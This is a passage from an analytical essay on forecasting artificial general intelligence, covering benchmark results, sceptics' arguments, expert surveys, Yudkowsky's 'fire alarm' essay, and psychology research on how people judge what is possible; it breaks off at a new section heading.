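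FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest tier had 50 research-level problems when Epoch launched it in July 2025, and the best score then was about 5%. Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected tier of 43 problems in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier that September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

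The two scores come from different problem sets, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original tier was faulty and the 2025 model had solved every faulty problem without receiving credit, its true score would have been only about 47%. OpenAI paid for many of the FrontierMath problems and has access to them, which is a reason for some caution about its own models' scores.

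These results count against reading the low scores as a sign that systems built on language models would stay bad at unfamiliar games or advanced mathematics. They don't show what text alone can teach, because developers also trained the models with rewards. Mathematics suited this training well, since a computer can check many of the answers.

### What the sceptics still hold

LeCun still thinks that language models are the wrong route. According to Citi Newsroom, he said at a conference in Paris that they don't understand the real world "because they are purely trained on text". That reason no longer describes models that also learn from images. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he gives a broader case for why models like GPT-4 will not lead to superhuman intelligence. One of his arguments compares amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000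 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

He estimated the text used to train a large language model at about 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about fifty times less. This shows that children receive far more data, but not that they need it. Much of what we see repeats what we saw a moment before, and children born blind also grow up intelligent.

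His practical test has held up better. In the same interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann Lecun*, he said that machines could not learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. In January 2026, after leaving Meta to start a company, he spoke at Davos. Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) summarises his view that the industry's work on language models will not produce a robot that can clear a dinner table. In September, Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quoted him as calling language models "not a viable path". Some evidence counts against him. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots putting dishes in the sink in homes new to them, using a model developed from one trained on images and text. But the robots often made mistakes, and the demonstration fell far short of showing that they could do the job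 as reliably as a ten-year-old.

Marcus's complaint about reliability has also lasted. In his 2022 essay he wrote that general intelligence would have to be like stainless steel, stronger and more reliable than its ingredients. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, 2026) reported that he disputed claims made in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI either.

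Researchers have found part of the reason language models state falsehoods with confidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will score higher than one that admits ignorance, so developers who aim for high scores encourage guessing. OpenAI reported that one of its models answered 75% of a set of factual questions wrongly, while a newer one that often declined to answer was wrong on 26%. The two models got almost the same number right, in both cases less than a quarter. So part of the problem comes from what developers reward, which they can change.

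Marcus's concern about world models has experimental support too. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a network on taxi routes in Manhattan, written as lists of turns. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its predictions contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67%. A model can learn the structure behind its data, as the Othello network did, but it can also perform very well without learning that structure properly, and the difference may not appear until something changes.

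### Refining a claim or moving the goalposts

Critics who revise a claim after a machine succeeds are sometimes only making it more exact, though they are often accused of moving the goalposts. The revision is more likely to be a clarification if it follows from reasons they gave before the success. They should also admit it if the old version was wrong.

By this standard Marcus's revision is partly fair. His 2022 essay attacked the idea that more data and larger networks would be enough, and it treated AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with search, as a hybrid. So he can consistently call a language model that runs code to solve a problem a hybrid too. But his title and much of his argument were about deep learning in general, which includes training a network by reward, so he narrows his original claim if he excludes the successes of that training.

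In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, a reply to LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, Marcus argues that a system can be a hybrid even if it learned to manipulate symbols. This definition is reasonable as a description of how a finished system works. But it would let him count a neural network that succeeded through deep learning alone as a hybrid, provided it had learned to use symbols. To keep his claim testable, he would have to say in advance how to tell whether a network has done this.

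LeCun was already talking about driving and physical common sense in 2022, so his dinner table example doesn't change his standard after the fact. But a robot dropping a plate doesn't show that he was right about the object on the table, because that claim concerned what a model could learn from text.

In December 2024, when o3 did well on his first test, Chollet said that we would know AGI had arrived when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 was such a task when it came out, so it fit a rule he had already stated. Under that rule, he would be wrong about a system he doesn't consider AGI if people tried to find such tasks and failed. This matters because new tests can look suspicious when a sceptic always has another one ready and so can never be proved wrong.

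*Against LLM Reductionism* lists common claims about language models, such as that they only memorise or cannot make plans, and argues that nobody knows enough about the models to be certain of any of these claims. The same argument applies to people who are certain that the models have no important limits. Enthusiasts can also change the standard for success by lowering it. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which is true of its 99.9% score with OpenAI's memory features but not of its 62.7% score under the same conditions as its rivals.

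## How "I don't see how" becomes a forecast

Someone who cannot see how to build AGI may conclude that it is far off rather than impossible. This claim is weaker, but it still doesn't follow, because the date depends on what everyone working on the problem will discover, and the speaker is judging by what they know now.

Yudkowsky criticised forecasts of this kind in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that not knowing how to do something is weak evidence about when somebody will do it. Ten years earlier he had written that an idea won't work until you know that it will. The two views are compatible if somebody else has the insight you lack.

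### Why fifty years can feel like two

A researcher looks at an unsolved problem, thinks "I don't see how to do it" and estimates that a solution is fifty years away. Yudkowsky argued that researchers make this estimate both when success is fifty years away and when it is two years away, as it was for Wilbur Wright in 1901. He did not claim that such estimates are always wrong, since people also said that powered flight was decades away when it really was. But if people would say "fifty years" in either case, their estimate is weak evidence of how far away success is.

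One reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. At the start, you should expect to need 20 rolls on average. Just before the roll that succeeds, you should still expect to need 20 more, although you will need only one. You know in advance that your last estimate will be far too high, even though your reasoning is correct.

Suppose that a breakthrough has one chance in fifty of coming in any given year, however long people have already waited. The average wait is then always fifty years, but the chance of a breakthrough within *n* years is

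1 − (49/50)ⁿ,

which is about 4% for two years and 18% for ten. So someone who says "fifty years" only because nobody has done it yet should still allow nearly one chance in five for the next ten years.

There are sometimes signs that a technology is coming. After physicists detected spare neutrons from uranium in 1939, a chain reaction looked much more likely than it had a year before. Yudkowsky accepted that people at the centre of a project notice such signs, and wrote that three months before his reactor started, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was decades away. Outsiders could not see what Fermi saw, and Yudkowsky thought that people forget this and judge what the best-informed people can do by what they know themselves.

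Yudkowsky also considered why heads of AI laboratories thought AGI was far away. They wrote that they did not know how to build it with current tools, that their current work was already very hard, and that current systems looked stupid to anyone who used them every day. Yudkowsky replied that tools improve quickly. When he asked on Twitter how long it takes for something the whole field can barely do with neural networks to become a week's work for one computer-science graduate, the most common answer was five years. He added that people at the frontier always find their work hard, because nobody pays them to do what a student can do in a week, so the work doesn't feel easier as the goal gets closer.

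Yudkowsky himself wrongly predicted in the essay that experts would find an AI impressively smart in conversation only when it was already an AGI. Since 2022, many experts have been impressed by chatbots that they do not regard as AGI. He seems not to have seen how a machine could converse well without being generally intelligent, as language models later did.

Failing to see how AGI could be built is still some evidence about when it will arrive. A reader who worked on applications of AI, and who thought AGI was probably further away than Yudkowsky did, argued this in a comment on his essay. She wrote that a secret laboratory might be far ahead of published research, but that the lack of any sign of one is weak evidence that none exists. New papers also surprised her about as often by how little researchers could do as by how much, which she doubted would happen if secret research were much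 more advanced. She gave no date for AGI because the dates she had produced under questioning were inconsistent. Her one confident prediction was that it would not arrive within five to ten years using only ideas already published in 2017.

The "fire alarm" in the title refers to how people react to danger. In a 1968 experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky inferred that an alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave, and predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would make it socially safe to worry about AI. The researcher Katja Grace (2021) replied that a group's beliefs can become much more accurate without any alarm, for example when a few people risk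 embarrassment first. Both views are compatible with any expected date for AGI.

### A question about the next two years

Yudkowsky also described a conference where a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage in the next two years. After a silence, two gave hesitant answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other a high score on Winograd schemas.

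A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or phrase that changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" mean the demonstrators. Guessing gets half right, and the best programs at the time got 50 to 60%. The panellist was quite confident that no program would reach 80 or 90% within two years, whatever techniques people used.

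By the time Yudkowsky published the essay, researchers had reported a score of about 70%, and he thought the panellist might be getting nervous. The two years ran out around the beginning of 2019. In February 2019 OpenAI reported that GPT-2 got 71% on the standard set of schemas, so the prediction held. But later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90%. The panellist who chose the robot was also right, by a much wider margin.

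Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that many schemas contained word associations that revealed the answer, so they did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. They built a larger set of similar problems, filtered out the ones with such clues, and found that the best methods scored between 59% and 79%, compared with 94% for people. Yudkowsky had described this pattern more generally, arguing that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, because some simple method turned out to work. When a machine passes a milestone, we may therefore learn more about how hard the milestone was than about how close AGI is.

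Yudkowsky thought the panel's silence showed that most predictions about AGI, near or far, did not come from any model of how the field would progress. He argued that anyone who can say what will be impossible in ten years should find it easy to name some lesser thing that will be impossible in two. In *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with most of the essay but thought this inference unfair, because even panellists with detailed models might have hesitated. They would have had to decide what "very confident" meant, since some people use it for 90% and others for 99%, and then think of many achievements and pick the least impressive. A wrong answer would have been embarrassing, and Demis Hassabis, who was in the room, might have set his company to work on whatever they named.

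Mowshowitz also denied that a long-term forecast has to rest on short-term ones. For example, you could think that so much work remains that even the fastest plausible progress would take decades, or that machine learning will master many more tasks but AGI needs something else. Neither view implies much about the next two years. One of his readers pointed out that scientists can predict changes in the climate even though they can't predict the weather.

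This is a good reply to the claim that long-term forecasts are always harder. But climate scientists can predict averages because they understand what drives them, such as the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and emits, and have tested their models against past records. Someone who forecasts that AGI is decades away needs similar grounds, and not seeing how to build it doesn't provide them. Another reader objected that if every success only shows that the task was easier than people thought, no success can count against the forecast. Mowshowitz's examples are consistent, but anyone who holds one of those views should be able to say what result would change it.

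### Two wordings, 77 years apart

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. Some forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 44 years. Others, chosen at random, forecast when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 121 years.

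An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation. The researchers' forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than their forecast for tasks, but it was 77 years later. Yudkowsky concluded that the researchers could not really estimate the date and were giving answers that seemed socially desirable.

A reader suggested instead that the researchers who forecast the automation of all occupations were trying to be consistent with their own earlier answers about particular ones, rather than to please anyone. Another reader confirmed that they gave dates for four occupations, then named one they thought machines would take over especially late, and only then gave a date for all occupations. Someone who has just put one occupation sixty years away will naturally put "all occupations" later still.

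This weakens Yudkowsky's claim about their motives but supports his view that they had no settled estimate. The reader who raised the objection still thought they could not have considered the question for even five minutes before. Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, who gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, still a gap of 69 years. The date for tasks was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before, so these forecasts can change a lot in a short time.

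### Forecasts that have come due

We can already check some forecasts for dates earlier than 2047. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and specialists in subjects such as AI when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. On average, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that this would happen by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%.

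In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. The olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own.

An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries, so the olympiad result alone doesn't show that the superforecasters were unreasonable. But they also underestimated how fast models would improve on other tests. Across the olympiad and three AI benchmarks, the institute found that the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists gave them 24.6%. One general advance in language models could have raised all the scores at once, so the four mistakes are not independent.

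The institute found a similar error in 2026. LiveCodeBench Pro is a collection of problems from programming contests. When it was introduced in June 2025, none of the models tested solved any of the hard problems without outside tools. The median forecast was that models would solve 14% of the hard problems, but they reached 33%. The institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

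These results are a reason not to rely on experts' low expectations for test scores, but they don't show how often those expectations were low because nobody knew how a model could do better. A forecaster might also choose a low number because past scores rose slowly or because they distrust hype in general.

Some confident predictions of success have failed too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Nine years later, demand for radiologists had grown. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, eight months after that period ended, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's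 merged code. A company that makes such a model probably uses it more than most companies do.

Hinton and Amodei could both see how a machine might do the work. Networks were already good at classifying images in 2016, and language models were already writing programs in 2025. They still got the date wrong, partly because a radiologist does more than classify images and partly because people take time to adopt a new tool.

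### Dates that stayed put or moved later

The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts of when "weakly general AI" will arrive. To count, a single system has to pass a version of Turing's test, score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari video game quickly. A LessWrong post from the spring of 2023 was titled *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. In July 2026, the median forecast for weak AGI was August 2028, still about two years away. It had moved later since August 2025, although models had improved on many tests.

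Part of this delay may come from the conditions. They include a version of Turing's test from a contest that is no longer held, and somebody has to show that a single system meets every requirement. The forecast date for a more demanding "general AI system" barely moved over the same three years. As of July 2026, it was October 2032.

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect a longer wait. In the spring of 2026 its median expert put AGI at 2050, and its median superforecaster at 2047. They used a demanding definition, under which AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. They also gave these dates on the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. For someone who holds both of the median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is

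0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4,

or 40%. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI in 2050" would make them sound more confident than they are.

These experts have underestimated test scores, but that doesn't mean their forecasts for AGI are too late. Models might continue to do better on tests than people expect while remaining too unreliable to replace a good lawyer or accountant. The experts' record is a reason to take earlier dates seriously, but nobody can use it to calculate how many years to subtract from 2050.

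*Beware of non evidence based argumentation* (2026) objects that people who give short timelines rely on stories, improvised models and mistaken arguments instead of evidence. Yudkowsky similarly complained that researchers who put AGI decades away had no models. Both complaints are fair when someone gives a confident date without reasons. But anyone who forecasts a machine that does not yet exist, whether for 2028 or 2050, has to go beyond direct evidence.

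### Less than one chance in a thousand

In 2025 one sceptic predicted online that there was "essentially no chance" of AGI by 2032. The sceptic put the probability significantly below 0.1% and was more than 95% confident in that judgement. The sceptic defined AGI as a system that is at least as reliable, adaptable and creative as a person and can learn from as few examples. That is a very high standard, and one commenter replied that machines could automate all human work without learning from so few examples.

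Much of the argument consists of obstacles that people can investigate. Language models might use up the available text by about 2028, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Larger models need more computing power, which is getting too expensive to keep increasing at the same rate. Developers have far less data on doing long tasks on a computer than they have ordinary text. In a trial by the research organisation METR, programmers who used an AI assistant took 19% longer to do their work.

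These are real reasons to expect slower progress, though some are weaker than others. METR's trial measured how much the tools of early 2025 helped experienced programmers, so it is weak evidence about the tools of 2032. The sceptic also expected models to fail at any video game they had never seen, but GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 a year later are evidence against that. Most importantly, the obstacles concern language models and similar systems. Even if they stopped all progress with those systems, somebody might find a different approach.

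The sceptic expected this to happen eventually, but wrote that nobody knew what the new approach would be and that there was "no telling how long" it would take to discover. Even if someone discovered it soon, the sceptic added, it was extremely unlikely to lead to AGI within seven years. The forecast now rests on a missing explanation instead of the obstacles, and not knowing how long something will take is no basis for almost ruling out seven years.

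A commenter who also doubted that language models would become AGI asked the sceptic for a reason, noting that today's kind of language model existed only in a paper or two in 2018 and that such models were solving olympiad problems by 2025. The sceptic cited a slower case, the 41 years between the invention of a key training method in 1970 and its success in recognising images, and called the judgement "just an intuition" from watching AI progress. The commenter said he would hardly have objected to a probability below 20%. With one example that took seven years and another that took 41, neither the commenter nor the sceptic had grounds for a probability below one in a thousand.

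A little arithmetic shows how much such a low figure requires. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody has already had the right idea, and a 5% chance that it would then lead to AGI by 2032. Together these give

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or 0.5%, five times the sceptic's upper limit, before counting any chance that language models succeed. Similarly, if the chance were the same every year, 0.1% over seven years would mean an average wait of about 7,000 years. The sceptic did not suggest anything like that, and so needed a reason why the next seven years would be much less promising than the years after them. The obstacles to improving language models supply no such reason for methods that nobody has tried.

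In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander responds to people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a "new paradigm". He argues that even if it does need one, how far away it is depends on how new the paradigm has to be. He lists the main steps towards today's language models: networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on people's ratings in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. The gaps between these steps are 43, seven, five and two years.

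The gaps may have shortened because far more people and money are now involved. They may also look shorter because we count smaller steps when they are recent. No idea has yet led to AGI, so none of these gaps is the time from a new idea to AGI, and they cannot show that AGI is close. But someone who says AGI needs a new idea still has to explain why the wait for that idea should resemble the 43 years after 1967 rather than the two years after 2022.

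## Why people make the mistake

Dennett accused philosophers of mistaking failures of imagination for insights into necessity. This was a guess about how people think, but psychologists have since tested a similar idea, mostly on children.

### Onion juice and alligators

In *Improbable or Impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether various events could happen in real life. Some events were ordinary, such as eating an apple; some were improbable, such as drinking onion juice or finding an alligator under the bed; and some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall. Children of all ages agreed with the adults about the ordinary and impossible events. But the four- to six-year-olds mostly said that the improbable events could not happen either, according to *Denying the possible*, a review of this research by Goulding,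 Shtulman and colleagues (2026). The eight-year-olds accepted more of the improbable events, but still far fewer than the adults did.

Shtulman and Carey concluded that young children judge whether an event is possible by trying to imagine circumstances in which it would happen. If they can't think of any, they take this as evidence that there are none. People reason the same way when they decide that no machine can do something because they can't see how it would.

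Children accept that some unlikely events are possible. If they see a bag with ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally agree that someone who draws a marble without looking could get the red one. They don't have to imagine how this could happen, because they can see the red marble.

### Explaining an event and still denying it

If Shtulman and Carey are right, a child who can explain how an event would happen should accept that it can happen. In 2017 Shaylene Nancekivell and Ori Friedman asked six- and seven-year-olds for such explanations. Some children said that a person with a pet peacock or a pet unicorn could have got it from a pet shop. After giving their explanations, the children still overwhelmingly denied that the events could happen in real life. Goulding and colleagues caution that the children may have been explaining how the events would happen in a story. Either way,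 the children were right to distrust some of their explanations, such as getting a unicorn from a pet shop.

Lane, Ronfard and colleagues (2016), in *Children's imagination and belief*, asked 39 children to close their eyes and imagine events such as a person making onion juice, and gave 39 others no such instruction. The two groups gave similar answers about what could really happen. But children in the first group were more likely to think an event could happen if they said they had managed to imagine it. This fits Shtulman and Carey's conclusion, but it could also be because children find it easier to picture things they already think are possible.

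In another experiment, researchers told children that a juicer squeezes the liquid out of whatever you put in it. This explanation made the children more willing to accept that someone could drink cauliflower juice when the example was pickle juice, but not when it was apple juice. A juicer works the same way in both cases, so the children seem to have needed to hear that people already make some strange juices.

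Explanations of strange events can help people accept that such events are possible. In *Improbable but Possible*, Shtulman, Goulding and Friedman trained 128 children aged four to twelve. About half learned to look for similar strange events that had really happened, and the rest learned to look for causes that could produce a strange event. Both groups then accepted more improbable events as possible, but only events of the kinds covered in the training. The children could use a precedent or a cause when someone pointed them to it, but didn't look for one when they met a new kind of event.

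### Three accounts of how children decide

Shtulman and Carey's explanation is now called the circumstances account. It fits the finding that causal information sometimes helps, but it doesn't explain why children who have just described a way for something to happen still deny that it could happen.

On the precedent account, children search their memory for something similar that has already happened. Goulding and Friedman, in *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, tested this with 120 children aged four to six. They told some children about a person with a pet elephant and others about a person with a pet dog, and then asked whether a person could have a pet zebra. The five- and six-year-olds mostly said yes to such questions after hearing about strange events like the elephant, and mostly said no after hearing about ordinary ones like the dog. Nobody had told them how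 anyone gets an elephant or a zebra. (The four-year-olds mostly said yes either way, which the researchers could not explain.)

In his doctoral thesis, Goulding (2021) reports that children did not accept improbable events unlike the one they had heard about, or impossible events like it. This makes it less likely that the children were just playing along with an adult who was saying strange things, because then they should have said yes to anything strange.

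Shtulman and Phillips proposed a third account, the normative one, in *Differentiating "could" from "should"* (2018), after finding that young children also deny that people can break rules. Many of the younger children in their study said that nobody could wear pyjamas to school or lie to a parent about school being closed. According to the normative account, young children haven't fully separated what can't happen from what shouldn't. The other two accounts don't easily explain these answers, because children have often broken such rules themselves and know both how it happens and that it has happened. But if rules were the main cause, children would deny rule-breaking more firmly than they deny onion juice, and they actually deny it less firmly.

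Goulding and colleagues suggest combining the accounts. Children may start by calling anything they don't expect "impossible". What they know about similar events would then explain why they accept pickle-flavoured ice cream sooner than an alligator under the bed. Thinking about causes would matter mostly when something prompts them to reconsider. This reading of the evidence is reasonable, but nobody has tested the combination as a whole.

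An inability to explain how an event could happen may not be what makes a child call it impossible. Children often justify the denial by repeating that the event is impossible, and even adults may find their reasons after making the judgement. Similarly, someone may decide that machines will never do something because it is unlike anything they have seen a machine do, and only then argue that nobody can explain how a machine could do it. Turing suspected this in 1950, when he wrote that people were generalising from the few kinds of machine they knew.

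### What adults accept without an explanation

Adults usually accept that improbable events can happen, so the claim that experts who argue about AI make the same mistake as young children is an inference, not a finding. In studies of what adults think possible, many have said that people could one day transplant a brain or travel across the Milky Way, though nobody knows how to do either. So adults do not generally treat a missing explanation as proof of impossibility.

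People may also rely on precedents when they judge what is possible. Goulding and Friedman (2021), in *Possibility judgments may depend on assessments of similarity to known events*, asked 56 American adults how sure they were that each of 80 events could ever happen. A separate group of 64 rated whether they had heard of each event, or something similar, really happening. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 is the maximum.

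Obvious cases raise that number, since anyone would expect eating an apple to score high on both ratings and walking through a wall to score low on both. Goulding and Friedman therefore separately analyzed the 18 events that people found neither clearly impossible nor clearly familiar. The correlation fell to 0.61, so similarity accounted for about 37% (0.61²) of the variation in how possible people thought these events were. The study can't show that remembering a similar event made anyone think an event possible, because different people gave the two ratings.

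If people judge what is possible partly by precedent, that would explain some judgements that their knowledge of causes can't. People usually agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few of them could name a biological process that rules out 200, but they know that some people have lived past 100 and have never heard of anyone coming close to 200. If people judge machines this way, they will underestimate a new kind of machine for which they know no precedent, and they may overestimate one that looks like a small step from a machine they know. Similarly, they might overestimate the prospects of a brain transplant because it sounds a bit like a heart transplant, though a surgeon would also have to reconnect the spinal cord, which nobody can do.

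When adults have to answer quickly, they become a little more likely to say, as children do, that immoral acts are impossible, but no more likely to say that improbable events are. Adults therefore don't seem to be suppressing a childhood tendency to reject everything unusual as impossible.

### Imagining how it would happen

Adults who accept that something is possible can still misjudge how likely it is. In *The Simulation Heuristic* (1982), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a series of steps that leads to it. In one of their examples, two travellers reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his plane left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students they asked, 96% thought the second man would be more upset, presumably because it is easier to imagine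 how he could have arrived five minutes earlier.

Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested whether the ease of imagining an event affects how likely people think it is. They told students that an illness was spreading on campus and asked some of them to imagine catching it. Compared with students who had only read the description, those who imagined easily pictured symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those asked to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it than the students who had only read about it. So struggling to imagine something can lower people's estimate of its probability, even when the difficulty is not evidence about how likely it is.

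Professional forecasters make a related error. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a conference on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first. But the typical estimate was 0.14% for the first and 0.47% for the second. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for a break in relations, and they found a break harder to believe without one.

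An AI researcher who can't picture a route to some capability may underestimate its probability in the same way. The error would be largest for a capability that machines could reach by many routes, none of them likely. Suppose there are twenty independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%, although someone who considered the routes one at a time would expect every one of them to fail. Real routes to a capability are rarely independent, since one missing idea might block several of them, and the chance is then usually lower.

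The same habit can make people too confident that something will happen. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group came to think the outcome it had imagined was more likely. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed many such experiments. He argued that people have to assume temporarily that an outcome is true in order to explain or imagine it, and that they then interpret the evidence on that assumption and find it harder to consider the alternatives afterwards.

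According to Koehler's review, people who explain why one outcome might happen become less overconfident if they also explain why a different one might. Someone who has written a detailed story about how AGI arrives in 2028 should expect the writing to have raised their confidence, and should try writing an equally detailed story in which it doesn't arrive. Someone who has spent years explaining why machines can't think should expect those explanations to have raised their confidence too.

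### The feeling of understanding

Doubters often ask for an explanation of how a machine would do something that they couldn't explain in people either. One reason they may not notice this is that people tend to overrate how well they understand how things work. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students at Yale to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood how things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks work. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of a few of these and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because they found they knew less than they had thought. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In later experiments, people were much less overconfident about how well they knew the plots of films or how to do things such as bake biscuits.

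In *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge looked for the same illusion in attitudes to medical AI. They asked people how well they understood how a doctor or a computer program checks skin for cancer. People thought they understood the doctor better, but when they tried to explain the process, their ratings fell more for the doctor than for the program, so they had overrated their understanding of the doctor in particular. Across five experiments with 2,699 participants, feeling that they understood doctors better made people more reluctant to rely on a program, and a short explanation of how the program works made them more willing.

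The experiments measured whether people would choose to use a person or a program, and people can refuse to use a program without doubting that it works. Still, the experiments show that people can object to a machine because they lack an explanation of how it works, while overlooking the same gap in their understanding of a person.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 judgements from people who saw whether someone or something had answered one question correctly, then judged how likely it was to get another right. These judgements followed consistent patterns that language models' abilities often didn't match. When the stakes were high, more capable models sometimes did worse on the questions people would have trusted them with.

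People's expectations about which abilities go together are reasonable when applied to other people. Someone who can solve a hard physics problem can nearly always count the letters in a word, but a language model may solve the problem and miscount the letters. An observer who sees only the miscount may conclude that the model can't do physics, while one who sees only the physics solution may trust the model too much. The study covered existing models, so it doesn't show how people decide whether a machine could ever do something. Researchers could test that directly by asking AI specialists about a capability that no machine yet has, giving only half of them a plausible account of how a machine might acquire it, and comparing their answers.

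### Past hype and the fear of looking foolish

People may also call something impossible because doing so is safer for their careers. AI researchers had reason to be careful. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government's science funders that the field had not delivered what it had promised, and most British universities then lost their AI funding. Funding fell again in the late 1980s, when companies found that rule-based programs were expensive to maintain. The journalist John Markoff wrote in 2005 that some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being seen as "wild-eyed dreamers".

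This is good evidence that researchers became careful about what they said in public, but much weaker evidence that the caution made their forecasts wrong. If a field has often promised too much, it is reasonable to expect less from its next promise. Simon's date for a computer chess champion was far too early, so people were right to doubt it. The caution becomes a mistake only when someone claims that a capability is impossible.

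The computer scientist Stuart Russell suspects that some of his colleagues had other motives for doubting that superhuman AI is possible. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he discusses a 2016 report by a panel of AI researchers organised by Stanford University, which said that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". Russell found this astonishing from a field that had spent sixty years defending its goals against philosophers who called them impossible, and he complained that the panel gave no argument. He suggests that the researchers may have wanted a reason not to worry that superhuman AI would be dangerous, and that they may also have been uniting against what they saw as attacks on their field.

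Russell knows the people involved, but he was guessing at their motives, and his reading of the sentence is a little harsh. The panel can doubt that there will ever be a race of superhuman robots like those in films without denying that a machine could match people. Even if the panel did have these motives, its claim could still be true.

The idea that people fear looking foolish has better experimental support, though not from AI. In experiments in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The students went along with the actors about 37% of the time, while people who answered without such a group were almost always right. When students could write their answers privately, they went along much less often. If people will deny what they can see in order to fit in, they may well keep quiet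 about a forecast that nobody can check for decades. This may partly explain why the panel that Yudkowsky questioned stayed silent.

Fear of embarrassment can't explain everything, though. The researchers in Grace's surveys did not have to defend their answers in front of colleagues, and many of them still put the automation of all occupations about a century away. The superforecasters who gave AI little chance of an olympiad gold medal had built their reputations on accuracy, so they had good reason to answer honestly. Social pressure also works in the other direction. The head of an AI company will find it easier to raise money by telling investors that AGI is close than by telling them it is fifty years away.

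## How much a missing explanation should count

How much a missing explanation should count depends on how good people are at finding explanations of that kind.

### The calculation

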